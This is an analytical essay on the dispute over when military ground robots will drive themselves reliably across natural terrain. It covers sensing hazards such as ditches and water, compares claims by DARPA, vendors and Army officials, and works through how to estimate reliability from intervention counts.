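# How soon military ground vehicles will drive themselves reliably across country: the dispute and the tests that would settle it

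## What is disputed, and why driving across country is hard

Armies have steered unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) by remote control for decades. The dispute is over whether combat-sized ones can now cross natural terrain under the control of their own software. Startups such as Overland AI and Field AI, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and some Army program offices say they can, or soon will. Sceptics, including Army officers and soldiers, say the vehicles still need too much human help to be worth taking to war.

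The two sides disagree about cross-country autonomy, which means driving by onboard software over natural terrain without relying on roads, a prepared map or a remote driver. Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, complain that many sources treat "unmanned" and "autonomous" as synonyms, although many unmanned vehicles are driven by a person over a radio link. Film of an empty vehicle crossing a field is therefore weak evidence of autonomy unless one knows who or what was driving. Luber and Navas want the Pentagon to field hundreds of autonomous ground vehicles by 2028, but even they grant that such vehicles do well on roads and prepared ground and still struggle elsewhere.

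### The vehicles and their jobs

Two of the vehicles in this dispute come from RACER, DARPA's 2021 to 2026 program on fast off-road autonomy without GPS or prepared maps. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes a 2-ton wheeled buggy 11 feet long and a 12-ton tracked machine 20 feet long, about the size of the robots the Army has wanted for combat. The Army originally planned three weight classes for its own program, the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), whose planned contract it dropped in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the light version was to weigh no more than 10 tons, and the Army considered it expendable. The medium version was to weigh 10 to 20 tons. The heavy version was to weigh 20 to 30 tons and was meant to survive as well as a crewed vehicle.

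Scouting is the hardest job for the software. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), Stuart Young, who managed RACER, describes robots going 12 or 15 km into enemy territory in place of human scouts, far from anyone who could free a stuck wheel. Breaching a minefield is a shorter job. The vehicle carries or tows a rocket-launched explosive line up to the mines, and the line blasts a lane for the troops behind. For resupply, Luber and Navas imagine many small vehicles taking separate routes to a frontline unit, so that an enemy could not cut them all off as he could a convoy. Much of that driving would be on roads. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) cited Army plans in which 70 to 85 percent of movement followed primary or secondary roads, so a robot could be useful to a supply unit long before it could follow tanks over a hillside.

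The fourth job is carrying weapons. The dispute here is about driving, not about whether a machine may choose whom to shoot, which is a serious question of law and ethics. An armed robot might drive itself to a vantage point and then hand the weapon to a human operator, which Luber and Navas describe as typical of the designs. Whether a vehicle carries a machine gun or water also doesn't depend on whether it drives itself.

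### From remote control to choosing a route

In teleoperation, a person drives the vehicle from a distance over a radio or cable link, watching through its cameras. The person makes all the driving decisions, so the vehicle has no driver if the link fails.

Following a lead vehicle is a little harder to automate. A human drives the first truck and the others repeat its path, so the software follows a route that has just been shown to be passable. The Army began fitting supply trucks with kits for this in 2017. The method depends on the followers staying close behind the leader, since the ground may otherwise change before they reach it.

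The next kind of driving is between waypoints, which are positions an operator marks in advance. How much autonomy this takes depends almost entirely on the spacing. If the operator has placed a point every few metres around each ditch, the route is already found and the software only has to steer. Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues (2025), in *Long Range Navigator (LRN)*, gave a 12-ton RACER vehicle a single point 660 m away across three hills, two of them with dense clusters of trees, and left it to find the route. Both count as waypoint driving. DARPA made a similar distinction when it first ran its heavy vehicle in Texas in 2023. The vehicle covered more than 30 miles in what the agency called a route-following mode, to test low-level control and collect data.

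At the top of the range, the vehicle receives a destination and finds its own way there. The National Research Council suggested that military vehicles at this level should perform roughly as well as a crewed vehicle would on the same mission, and that benchmark is still hard to improve on.

People remain involved at all of these levels. In trials, a safety operator in or near the vehicle can stop it or take control. An intervention is any moment when a person takes over, redirects or rescues a vehicle that was meant to drive itself. Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of intervention counts, but studies differ in what they count. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, recorded an intervention when their vehicle was about to drive into dangerous terrain, and also when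 it had committed itself to a route from which it could reach the goal only by doubling back. Schmittle and colleagues, who were interested in long-range route choice, excluded cases where the robot failed to perceive a nearby obstacle. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a soldier would still have had to walk over and help the vehicle in those cases.

Whether a robot is worth having also depends on how much human effort it takes to run. Luber and Navas report a "one robot, two soldiers" problem from several field experiments, in which running the robot took more effort than it saved. The hope is for a high fan-out, where one operator can keep many robots working at once.

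### One kilometre of ground

If the two-ton buggy has to reach a goal one kilometre away with no road and nobody aboard, it relies on its autonomy stack, the software that perceives terrain, estimates position, plans a path and controls the vehicle. All of this software has to run on board because GPS and communications are often unreliable off road (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaTruck*). It uses cameras and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) to map the nearby ground, and gives each patch a penalty that is small for bare soil, larger for brush and prohibitive for a tree trunk. The planner searches for a path with a low total penalty, the vehicle drives the first part of it, and the cycle repeats with fresh data. On the small research truck that Rana and colleagues built, the planner tries 600 candidate paths up to 50 times a second, each reaching two seconds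 ahead, which is 20 m at a speed of 10 m/s.

The buggy also must not drive too slowly, because RACER's first aim was to match an M1 Abrams tank. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, Young put the tank's average pace across varied terrain at about 28 km/h.

After 200 metres the buggy meets tall grass, and the software must judge whether to push through or go round. Going round needlessly wastes time, but pushing through can mean hitting a hidden rock, which can break a wheel and end the mission. Software that goes by shape alone treats a stand of grass as a solid object. In 2002 the National Research Council described vehicles that wandered erratically across open fields as they dodged one clump after another. More than twenty years later, *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) reports that its software could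 not tell high grass from trees or rocks in its hardest simulated environment, and took poor routes as a result. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports the opposite mistake, in which one planner missed rocks under a layer of leaves and drove into a pocket of obstacles. A more cautious planner, working from geometry, got stuck on the same course.

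More training data would help, but Young told AFCEA that his teams would never have as much as developers of road cars have, because off-road situations vary too much. At one site the vehicles encountered barbed-wire fences, for which the software had no category.

Beyond the grass lies a ditch. Engineers call a hazard below ground level a negative obstacle, and the trouble with it is geometry. A rock stands up into the sensor's view. A hole shows only as a gap between its near and far edges, and from low down and far off the gap closes almost to nothing. For a sensor at height $h$ looking at a hole of width $w$ from a distance $x$, the visible angle in radians is roughly

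$$\theta \approx \frac{h\,w}{x\,(x+w)}$$

Seen from a sensor 2 m above the ground, a hole 1 m wide spans about one degree vertically at 10 m and a quarter of a degree at 20 m. A rock 1 m tall spans nearly six degrees at 10 m and three at 20 m. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the rock's angle by about half and the hole's by about three quarters.

Whether the vehicle sees the hole in time depends on how far it needs to stop. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* (2021) uses the standard formula

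$$R_{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + vT_r + B$$

where $v$ is speed, $\mu$ the friction of the ground (0.65 for off-road surfaces), $g$ gravity, $T_r$ a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and $B$ a safety margin of 2 m. At the tank's 28 km/h this comes to 8.7 m. The same study calculated that a lidar on the vehicle would detect a hole 1 m across and 0.6 m deep from less than 10 m away, which leaves about a metre to spare at best. In its more detailed simulation the lidar never detected the hole at all. That was one size of hole and a single roof-mounted lidar, and better sensors will do better, but they cannot escape the low viewpoint. For depressions less than a metre wide, the National Academies' *Autonomous Behavior Technologies*, a chapter of the 2002 report, put the limit at about 20 m.

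Once the software has found a ditch, the right response depends on the vehicle and its speed. A long tracked vehicle may roll over a gap that would trap a buggy's front wheels. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a vehicle accelerated and jumped a man-made ditch, but the same software steered round it when the researchers restricted the planner to low speeds.

Suppose instead that rain has filled the ditch. The sensors detect a flat surface, but the water could be shallow or deep. The 2002 chapter noted that software could find standing water but not estimate its depth, and that it detected mud only some of the time. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021) lists mud and water among hazards that do not show up in the shape of the ground, and records that they immobilised robots. A human driver who is unsure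 can climb out and probe the bottom with a stick. The buggy has to ford the water, go round it or ask for help. If it gets stuck on a scouting job, somebody must either abandon it or go forward to fetch it, facing the danger it was sent to spare them.

The vehicle next reaches a bank of wet clay. Lidar can measure how steep the bank is, but not how well the tyres will grip. *Verti-Arena* (2025) notes that on a slope that is too steep for it, a vehicle may spin its wheels, lose traction or tip over. Rana and colleagues add that tyre slip changes with surface and speed, and depends on quantities that are hard to measure and differ from site to site. Poor grip also makes it harder to stop in time. Halving the friction in the stopping formula increases the stopping distance from 8.7 m to more than 13 m, which is longer than the distance at which the lidar was supposed to find the hole.

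Researchers often study such dangers one at a time. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes tests of rollover safety on a full-size military buggy with a safety operator aboard. The software already had a 3D reconstruction of the terrain and obstacles. This is a sound way to test control, but it doesn't test whether the vehicle would have correctly identified the bank.

The last obstacle is a wall of trees with the goal behind it. A person looking at the camera image might see an opening far to the left, but the planner may miss it because its detailed map covers only nearby ground. On the 12-ton vehicle that Schmittle and colleagues used, the map reached 50 m in every direction, which a vehicle at tank pace covers in under seven seconds. Planners commonly treat all the unknown ground beyond the map as equally hard to cross, so the vehicle heads straight for the goal. In their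 test, the vehicle did this, drove into a treeline, backed out, and became trapped on the next hill, where a person had to drive it for 60 m. When they added software that picked out distant openings from camera images, the vehicle needed no help, though it travelled 1,435 m instead of 942 m. They ran each version once.

Sivaprakasam and colleagues, some of them at Field AI, tried a similar remedy on an all-terrain vehicle over five courses totaling more than 1,500 m. Adding their long-range prediction to the local map cut interventions from 16 to 2 and total time from 504 seconds to 326. They chose goals that the vehicle could not reach in a straight line or by following a simple trail, so the gain would be smaller on open ground. Still, the result suggests that such vehicles need much of their help because they can't see far enough ahead, and that software can reduce this problem.

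Getting out of a dead end also takes memory. In *WildOS* (2026), a planner that kept a record of unexplored openings reached a blocked fence line, turned back and found the longer way round on every run. The Long Range Navigator, which had no such record, also turned back, but it repeatedly saw the same blocked opening and returned to it until a person moved the robot. Sivaprakasam and colleagues still listed memory as future work in July 2026. A retreat that is routine for a human driver can leave a robot in the open for minutes, or make it call for help over a radio that the enemy may be jamming.

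### Why aircraft and boats have it easier

An aircraft above the treetops avoids these problems. It has no ditches to cross and seldom meets a hidden rock, and a drone that is unsure of the way ahead can usually climb. Even so, the National Research Council said in 2002 that rudimentary unmanned aircraft had taken more than 40 years to develop in a "relatively simple" environment. A boat in open water has to deal with waves, other ships and shallows, but it does not have to work out every few metres whether the surface ahead will bear its weight.

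Raising the sensor also makes hazards easier to detect. In the 2021 simulations, a lidar on a drone 40 m up found the metre-wide hole from 60 to 110 m away, far beyond the ground vehicle's stopping distance. This is one reason to send a drone ahead of the buggy, although the drone would not measure how deep the water is.

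## Stating each side's claim so that it can be checked

Hardly anyone in this dispute says how far a vehicle will drive, over what ground or with how much help. Without those details, neither a promise of success nor a prediction of failure can be proved wrong. Many of the people making these claims also stand to gain from selling vehicles, attracting investors or defending a program, which is a reason to ask them for numbers even though it doesn't make them wrong.

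### Who expects it soon

DARPA made the boldest official statement on 14 January 2026, as RACER was ending. It said its vehicles had shown in tests the previous autumn that they could cross complex terrain without human intervention. One heading reads "No Babysitter Needed", but the announcement does not give the number of interventions or the distance driven. Stuart Young's figure of 12 or 15 km is the length of a scouting job he has in mind, not a test result. Young was also looking for people to continue the work, and told private equity firms that RACER's end left them "a lot of commercial opportunity".

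Byron Boots, who co-founded and runs Overland AI, says in Defense Advancement's *Backing Secured for Military UGV Autonomy Software* that new funding will help the company create software for uncrewed vehicles "in any contested terrain". Taken literally, that includes bogs and boulder fields. The company was more specific later, reporting in an April 2026 release carried by ASDNews that four of its ULTRA vehicles had worked with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division by day and night, over distances of more than 10 km. It did not report how often soldiers had to help, or how much of the driving was on roads and tracks.

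Boots knows the subject well. The U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* reports that the Army Research Laboratory invited him in 2018 to try his machine-learning research on military vehicles. He also has investors to satisfy, because Overland AI raised $32 million in a round led by the venture firm 8VC, according to Maginative's *Overland AI Raises $32 Million to Advance Ground Autonomy for Defense*.

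Pat Acox is vice-president for defence at Forterra, which sells driving software to the military. In *The Autonomy Triad*, an undated essay that cites a 2025 study, he argues that "the technology is already here" and that only the will to use it is missing. He blames low spending for the slow progress, noting that in fiscal 2021 the Pentagon spent $2.8 billion on unmanned aircraft and $241 million on UGVs. But the Pentagon would be likely to spend little whether it had neglected a working technology or had judged that the technology didn't work yet. Acox gives no distances or intervention counts either. He also asks for more vehicles in realistic exercises so that the military can learn their limitations, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with his claim that only will is missing.

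Luber and Navas's July 2025 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center is more a recommendation than a forecast. They want the Pentagon to have hundreds of autonomous ground vehicles by the end of fiscal 2028, in September of that year, and to stop buying new ground vehicles that lack autonomy. Luber had worked on proposals at Anduril, a defence company taking part in one of the Pentagon's ground-autonomy projects. They call a vehicle autonomous if it can do "some or all" of its work without direct human input. A supply truck that follows the truck ahead would qualify, so the Pentagon could meet the 2028 target without owning any vehicle that can drive itself across open country.

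Dates from the Army itself are rarer. In August 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) quoted an Army official named Rasch on a plan to put a company's autonomy software into ground robots the Army already had. The next step, for two platoons, was planned for October to December 2026. However, Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* reports that by December 2025 Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, was saying the Army had not decided which parts of this plan to keep.

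James Crowell, whose small company sells UGVs to the Army, expects fully unmanned units of ground vehicles, drones and boats within five years, or by mid-2031, according to Small Wars Journal's *Army looks to small UGVs as Ukraine war reshapes battlefield robotics* (2026). His rover weighs 700 or 1,500 pounds and can run by remote control, so such units could exist without any cross-country autonomy.

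### Who expects it later

General James Rainey took the sceptical side while he ran Army Futures Command, the Army's modernisation headquarters. He said a robot tank that could do 70 km/h in six feet of mud might exist someday, "but that ain't happening anytime soon".

The date of that remark matters because companies have released a lot of software since. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s not translating’* is undated but places the remark at an Association of the US Army breakfast. *Rainey* (Thompson, 2023), an official account of the same talk, dates it to 13 December 2023 and mentions the same two experimental platoons, in Georgia and California. Rainey spoke nearly two years before the tests that DARPA celebrated in January 2026.

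He also set an unrealistically high standard. Seventy km/h is two and a half times an Abrams tank's average speed across country, and no crewed tank would manage it in six feet of mud. Rainey's point was that dreams of robot tanks were keeping the Army from using simpler robots, which could carry ammunition and batteries or take four wounded soldiers at a time to the rear. He said those things were "happening right now". Thompson quotes him warning that anyone who tries to replace people or combat vehicles with robots is on a "vision quest" that will take a long time.

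Rainey's one complaint about actual driving was that he was tired of watching one Army truck follow another around a parking lot and run over the curb. That is a fair criticism of the trucks he saw. Following a leader is much easier than crossing open country, but failing at it in 2023 is weak evidence about different software in 2026.

Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025) reports that by March 2025 he was describing a robot that could clear a building or lay an explosive line charge. Laying a line charge is the minefield job that DARPA and an Army engineer brigade demonstrated seven months later, so the sceptic and the enthusiast wanted the same machine for at least that job.

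More recent sceptics focus less on mud than on testing. Ben Fernandes, a retired Army colonel who has spent years researching robotics for the Army and Navy, told Small Wars Journal in June 2026 that there had not been enough experimentation or development to get UGVs ready for production. He still expects them to become the first line of attack or defence. Like Acox, he thinks Army leaders have been slow to adopt them, but he disagrees with Acox about the state of the technology.

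The Congressional Research Service records that an Army official had been blunter after a software assessment in June 2024, saying that industry was "nowhere near where people think" off road. Enthusiasts also call the problem hard, which is a weaker claim. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, described the ground as "the hardest thing possible" in Breaking Defense (2024) while defending the decision to press ahead with the RCV.

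### The middle position

Miller stands somewhere between the two camps. On 6 December 2025 he told Breaking Defense that some vendors were "really, really good at off-road autonomy", while others were better on roads. He wanted to pick companies for particular missions, such as breaching or reconnaissance, instead of one that could do everything. He compared the vendors with one another but gave no measure of how reliable their vehicles are, so a company far ahead of its rivals could still have a vehicle that would get stuck on a scouting mission.

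The Army is trying to supply a common scale through UxS, its Unmanned Systems effort, which began in August 2025 and compares commercial off-road driving software. Michael Rose, the chief technology officer of the office in charge, said in August 2026 that he wanted a "true head-to-head comparison" of where industry stood. Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026) explains that competing companies now run their software on the same model of light vehicle, and that the manufacturer has delivered twelve. Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI shared $15.5 million under the original contracts, and all three say they are still taking part. If the Army publishes the results, they should be better evidence than any of the statements above.

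### Different machines and different promises

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from discussing different vehicles and tasks, so Rainey, Acox and Crowell could all be right. Rainey was talking about replacing a tank. Acox's examples include a Marine Corps missile launcher and a project for moving fuel and ammunition, neither of which obviously has to keep up with tanks over a hillside. Crowell's rover weighs less than a family car.

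The two sides are not always talking about the same software. Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024) reports that companies objected to the Army's plan to run the RCV on software it had developed itself, and wanted it to look for a working commercial product. Miller confirmed in December 2025 that the Army had dropped its own software. A sceptic who cites trials of that software can fairly criticise the Army's judgement, but the trials show little about what Overland AI or Forterra can do.

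Some claims don't make clear whether the vehicle drove itself or a person drove it remotely. In an interview on Dailymotion, a speaker for Overland AI says that Army engineers have used the company's "fully unmanned" vehicles and "driven them multiple miles" off road. The vehicles may well have driven themselves, but the statement would also be true if the engineers had driven them remotely.

Sales also don't show that a vehicle works. In Sacra's *Scott Sanders, Chief Growth Officer at Forterra, on autonomy for every vehicle*, Sanders says Forterra will deploy more than 200 systems in one year. That is good evidence of demand, but to treat it as evidence of cross-country autonomy, we would need to know where the systems drove and how often people had to step in.

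### What "robust" has to cover

In 2002 the National Research Council found no evidence that the perception software of the day could support a cross-country traverse "of tactical significance, at tactical speeds, under combat conditions". The finding is old, but its wording is still a useful test because a vehicle must meet all three conditions at once. Crossing a wide valley at a crawl would not be enough, nor would driving fast round a familiar test track, which lacks both tactical significance and combat conditions.

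For this dispute, robust cross-country autonomy should mean that a vehicle can consistently reach a given destination over unfamiliar natural ground. It should travel about as fast as a human driver would on the same mission, in whatever weather and light it encounters. It should not need GPS, a radio link or a person standing by to rescue it, and it should still reach its destination when an enemy is trying to stop it.

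"Unfamiliar" is the easiest of these conditions to fudge. Young says that RACER's teams can retrain their software for a new environment in a day, where it used to take weeks. This helps an army that has to move at short notice, but it also means that the software may have been trained on the local terrain just before a trial. Anyone making a claim should therefore state whether data was collected there, and when.

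What distance is tactically significant depends on the job. A scout might need to go 12 km, which takes about 26 minutes at the tank's average speed of 28 km/h, while a breaching vehicle may have to cover only the last stretch before a minefield. For speed, the Council's benchmark of a crewed vehicle works better than a fixed figure such as 28 km/h, which would be easy to reach on firm desert but dangerously fast in a wood.

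The Council also complained that nobody had evaluated off-road perception at night, in bad weather or through obscurants such as smoke. Success in one climate doesn't show that a vehicle will be reliable in another. Peck (2026) reports in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* that in December 2026 the Army was still preparing to test supply robots for the Arctic at Camp Ripley in Minnesota.

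An enemy may jam GPS and radio together, so a vehicle has to cope with losing both. Bush called the radio link "foundational" to the RCV. A vehicle that halts whenever its link drops could still be useful to a supply unit, but would be poorly suited to scouting.

A claim that vehicles can drive themselves should include how many people were watching and what they could do, because two runs with no interventions could have been supervised very differently. In one, a soldier might glance at six vehicles on a screen. In the other, an engineer with a stop button might follow each vehicle in a truck.

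The usual way to test a vehicle against an enemy is a force-on-force exercise, in which a unit fights a live opposing force with simulated weapons. Such an exercise can show whether a vehicle gets through when people are hunting it, but it is less good at showing why a vehicle failed.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) offers a way to organise these conditions. ALFUS came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2003 with engineers from the military, other agencies and industry. It describes an unmanned system along three axes: the complexity of its mission, that of its environment, and its independence from human help.

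They use a washing machine to show why independence is not enough. It runs a wash cycle without help, but no one would call it highly autonomous. Likewise, a UGV that crosses a mown field alone has shown independence only in an easy environment.

Terrain, weather, light and the loss of GPS belong mainly to the environment axis. Distance, speed and the enemy belong to the mission axis, and supervision belongs to the human independence axis, although the framework's authors accept that the axes overlap. They also consider averaging the three scores into one index, but conclude that this would probably oversimplify. It certainly would for this dispute, because a vehicle that crossed a lawn alone could get the same average as one that crossed a ravine with a person guiding it.

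ALFUS works better as a checklist than as a measuring instrument. Huang and colleagues say that how to measure a machine's abilities is still an open issue, and they leave performance to what they call a hidden or fourth axis. A vehicle that gets through once in three attempts might therefore have much the same ALFUS description as one that always gets through, so a claim has to give the success rate separately.

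### Making "fully autonomous off-road" checkable

The phrase "fully autonomous" now appears in military news as well as in advertising. A Joint Base San Antonio article used it to describe the vehicle that Overland AI brought to an Army exercise in 2025. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) used it to describe what the Marine Corps was buying. In Defence Blog's *Overland AI demos self-driving tactical vehicle to US forces*, Boots speaks of "fully autonomous tactical vehicles" after an exercise in which soldiers tested how the system handled rugged terrain with "minimal human intervention".

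The terminology volume of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) defines fully autonomous operation as accomplishing a mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Under that definition, a mission completed with minimal intervention isn't fully autonomous, and the term can't be applied at all until someone states the scope. "Autonomous" alone is an even weaker claim, because Huang's terminology allows it whether or not there is further human interaction during the mission.

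Here is a version of "fully autonomous off-road" that could prove false:

> Before the end of 2027, an unmanned two-ton buggy will reach a point 12 km away on at least nine of ten runs, at night and in rain, over roadless ground where nobody has trained its software. It will have no GPS and no radio except an emergency stop. It will take no longer than a soldier driving the same kind of buggy, and nobody will steer it, add a waypoint or free it if it gets stuck on the way.

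The numbers are there only to show the form. With these ones, two failed runs out of ten would refute the claim. The original phrase left out nearly everything that makes this possible:

- which vehicle, and by what date
- how far it would go, and over what ground
- whether its software had trained there
- whether it would get one destination or a string of waypoints
- how fast it would be compared with a human driver
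- the weather and the light
- whether it would have GPS and a radio link
- what would count as help
- how many attempts it would get, and how many could fail

The longer version deliberately leaves out the enemy, because if a buggy is shot on its third run, testers can't learn whether it could have crossed the next ditch. It makes more sense to test the driving first and then repeat the runs against an opposing force, as a separate claim with its own success rate.

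Sceptics also need to state their claim so that it can be checked. "Not anytime soon", like "any contested terrain", is too vague to be proved wrong. Rainey said it three years ago, and nobody can tell from the words whether the period he had in mind has ended. A sceptic could make a checkable claim by denying the statement above for the same vehicle, conditions and date.

### The claims side by side

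| Subject | What the speaker claims or proposes | Speaker and date | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Vehicles can cross complex terrain without intervention, GPS or a prepared map | DARPA, January 2026 | Already shown in autumn 2025 |
| Driving | The technology exists and only will is missing | Acox, undated | Now |
| Driving | Some vendors are very good off road | Miller, December 2025 | Now |
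| Driving | Software for "any contested terrain" | Boots, undated | No date |
| Driving | Industry is far behind expectations off road | Army official, 2024 | As of June 2024 |
| Driving | A robot tank doing 70 km/h in deep mud | Rainey, December 2023 | Not "anytime soon" |
| Support | Robots carry supplies and wounded alongside soldiers | Rainey, December 2023 | Now |
| Fielding | UGVs need more experiments and development before production | Fernandes, June 2026 | No date |
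| Fielding | Ground robots with a company's autonomy software for two platoons | Rasch, August 2025 | October to December 2026 |
| Fielding | Hundreds of vehicles that do "some or all" of their work without direct input | Luber and Navas, July 2025 | Fiscal 2028 |
| Fielding | Fully unmanned units | Crowell, June 2026 | Mid-2031 |

Only the last three rows have a deadline, and all three deadlines are for fielding. The Army could miss them even if the software drove well, because budgets and plans change. It could also meet them with vehicles that need a person for every difficult stretch. None of these speakers has named a date by which they would admit to being wrong about driving across country.

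## Calculating reliability from interventions

A trial report usually gives a distance and a number of interventions. Anyone deciding whether to send a robot scouting needs to know how likely it is to arrive without help. A short formula estimates that likelihood from the trial figures, but it assumes that interventions are equally likely on every stretch of the route, which isn't true off road.

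The formula starts from the mean distance between interventions, $M$, which is the distance driven under autonomy divided by the number of interventions. A vehicle that drives 20 km by itself and needs help four times has an $M$ of 5 km.

### From a count to a chance of success

Suppose that every stretch of ground is as likely to cause an intervention as any other. If $M$ is 5 km, each 100 m then carries about a 2 percent chance of one. A 15 km scouting run contains 150 such stretches, and the vehicle has to get through all of them, so its chance of finishing without help is $0.98^{150}$, or about 5 percent. Cutting the route into ever shorter pieces gives the exact formula for a mission of length $d$:

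$$P = e^{-d/M}$$

A vehicle whose $M$ equals the length of the mission finishes without help only 37 percent of the time, so a dependable vehicle needs an $M$ many times longer than the mission. Solving the formula for $M$ gives $M = -d/\ln P$, so a 90 percent chance of finishing 15 km without help requires an $M$ of about 142 km.

| Mean distance between interventions | Chance of 1 km without help | Chance of 15 km without help | Distance without any intervention that would show it |
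|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 37% | less than one in a million | 3 km |
| 5 km | 82% | 5% | 15 km |
| 15 km | 94% | 37% | 45 km |
| 50 km | 98% | 74% | 150 km |
| 142 km | 99% | 90% | 427 km |

The last column is about proving reliability. A few kilometres without an intervention aren't enough, because an unreliable vehicle can manage them by chance. If a vehicle's true $M$ were 142 km, it would have only a 5 percent chance of covering 427 km without an intervention, and a less reliable vehicle would have a smaller chance. A team whose vehicle covers those 427 km without an intervention can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that $M$ is at least 142 km. As a rule of thumb, the distance driven without an intervention has to be three times the $M$ the team wants to show.

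At an Abrams tank's average speed of 28 km/h, driving 427 km takes about 15 hours, which an army or a funded company can easily manage. But one intervention during the drive raises the required distance to about 675 km, and two raise it to nearly 900 km.

Testers can also count whole missions. If a vehicle completes 29 separate 15 km runs in a row without help, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 90 percent. This method needs no assumption about where on the route the vehicle is likely to need help, but the runs still have to resemble the missions that matter. The evidence weakens quickly with fewer runs. Nine clean runs out of ten show, with the same confidence, only that the true rate is above about 61 percent.

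### Why interventions cluster

In real trials, interventions cluster on difficult ground. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drove a Warthog, a wheeled research robot, five times along a 1,277 m route. In each run it needed no interventions on 381 m of parking lot or 221 m of grass, one in 319 m beside a building and two in 356 m of woods. The mean distance between interventions was 413 m for the whole route but only 165 m for the woods. For a 1 km drive through similar woods, the route average gives a 9 percent chance of finishing without an intervention, while the woods average gives 0.2 percent.

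The contrast was sharper when the robot used simpler software that judged the ground by its shape. It still crossed the parking lot without help, but in the grass it drove an average of only 9 m between interventions.

If the planner knows the ground, the formula is easy to repair. Each type of terrain gets its own $M$, and the exponents add up:

$$P = e^{-(d_1/M_1 + d_2/M_2 + \cdots)}$$

A vehicle on a 15 km run with 12 km of open ground, where $M$ is 50 km, and 3 km of woods, where $M$ is 1 km, would have about a 4 percent chance of finishing without help. Nearly all of the risk lies in the woods. If the vehicle could avoid them by driving 6 km over open ground instead, its chance would rise to 70 percent. A claim about reliability therefore depends heavily on who picks the route.

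Weather is harder to account for because nobody can choose it. Suppose a vehicle averages three interventions per 15 km mission, which is an $M$ of 5 km. If half the days are wet, and the vehicle never needs help on dry days but needs it an average of six times per mission on wet ones, it will finish about half of its missions alone. The basic formula predicts 5 percent. So when conditions vary from day to day, the formula underestimates how often the vehicle will finish alone overall, but overestimates it for bad days. A commander who knew which days were bad could still use such a vehicle effectively, but couldn't identify those days from the average.

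Clustering also undermines calculations of how much testing is enough. Driving 427 km across firm desert shows very little about how a vehicle will handle wet clay. Repeating one route has a similar weakness. The Warthog's remaining interventions were at a closed gate, a fallen branch and a dummy of a person, apparently in the same three places on every run. The five runs totalled 6.4 km and showed that the robot behaves consistently, but they repeated the same 1.3 km of ground.

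### What "99 percent autonomous" leaves out

Developers often report the share of a route that the vehicle drove by itself. The number of takeovers behind that share depends on how long each one lasted. If $A$ is the autonomous share and $L$ the length of a typical takeover, the distance from one takeover to the next is

$$\frac{L}{1-A}$$

If a vehicle drives 99 percent of the distance itself and each takeover lasts 10 m, an operator takes over once per kilometre, or fifteen times on a 15 km scouting run. If each takeover lasts 100 m, the operator takes over once every 10 km. Takeovers are often short, since backing a robot away from a tree or steering it round a log may take only a few metres. A vehicle can therefore have a very high autonomy percentage and still need help every few minutes.

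In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of their terrain-judging software on a Husky A200, a small wheeled robot, over the same route of about 1.1 km on the same day. The best version scored 99.0 percent autonomy but still needed three interventions, or one about every 370 m. If the percentage refers to distance, a person drove only about 11 m in total, an average of less than 4 m each time. Another version also needed three interventions but scored 97.7 percent because its takeovers were longer.

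The version with 97.7 percent also drove the longest stretch without help, 810 m, more than twice its average. A longest stretch is a poor measure of reliability, though developers like to quote it. It is by definition the best part of the record, and it tends to grow the more a team drives, even if the software never improves.

The percentage also leaves out speed. The Warthog's autonomy rose from 59.6 percent with the simpler software to 97.0 percent with the better one, but the time for the route rose from 45 minutes to 65, or about 1.2 km/h. The better software paused to send images of blocked ground to GPT-5 over the internet, so it also depended on a data link that a scout might not have.

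### What counts, and which runs count

All three of the Warthog's remaining interventions were at real obstacles. Jiao and colleagues call these true positives, meaning that the robot was right to stop. They included these stops in the total, but a developer who counted only mistakes could report the same runs as free of interventions. The distinction matters less to a soldier, because a robot alone has nobody to open the gate or drag the branch away, as a human driver would have done.

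Bonilla and colleagues class an intervention as minor if the software assessed the ground correctly but the planner could not handle a sharp turn or a fork in the trail. They class it as major if the software assessed the ground wrongly, so that the robot headed for a hazard or rejected safe ground. They sorted the interventions by hand from video and reported the combined total. Counting only major interventions would give a longer mean distance between interventions for the same driving.

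It is easy to miscalculate the distance between interventions if a paper doesn't make clear what its intervention count covers. The summary of *PIVOT* reports five trials totalling 6.4 km and a fall in interventions from 11 to 3. Dividing 6.4 km by 3 gives about 2.1 km between interventions, five times the 413 m the summary gives. The 413 m figure makes sense only if there were three interventions in every run.

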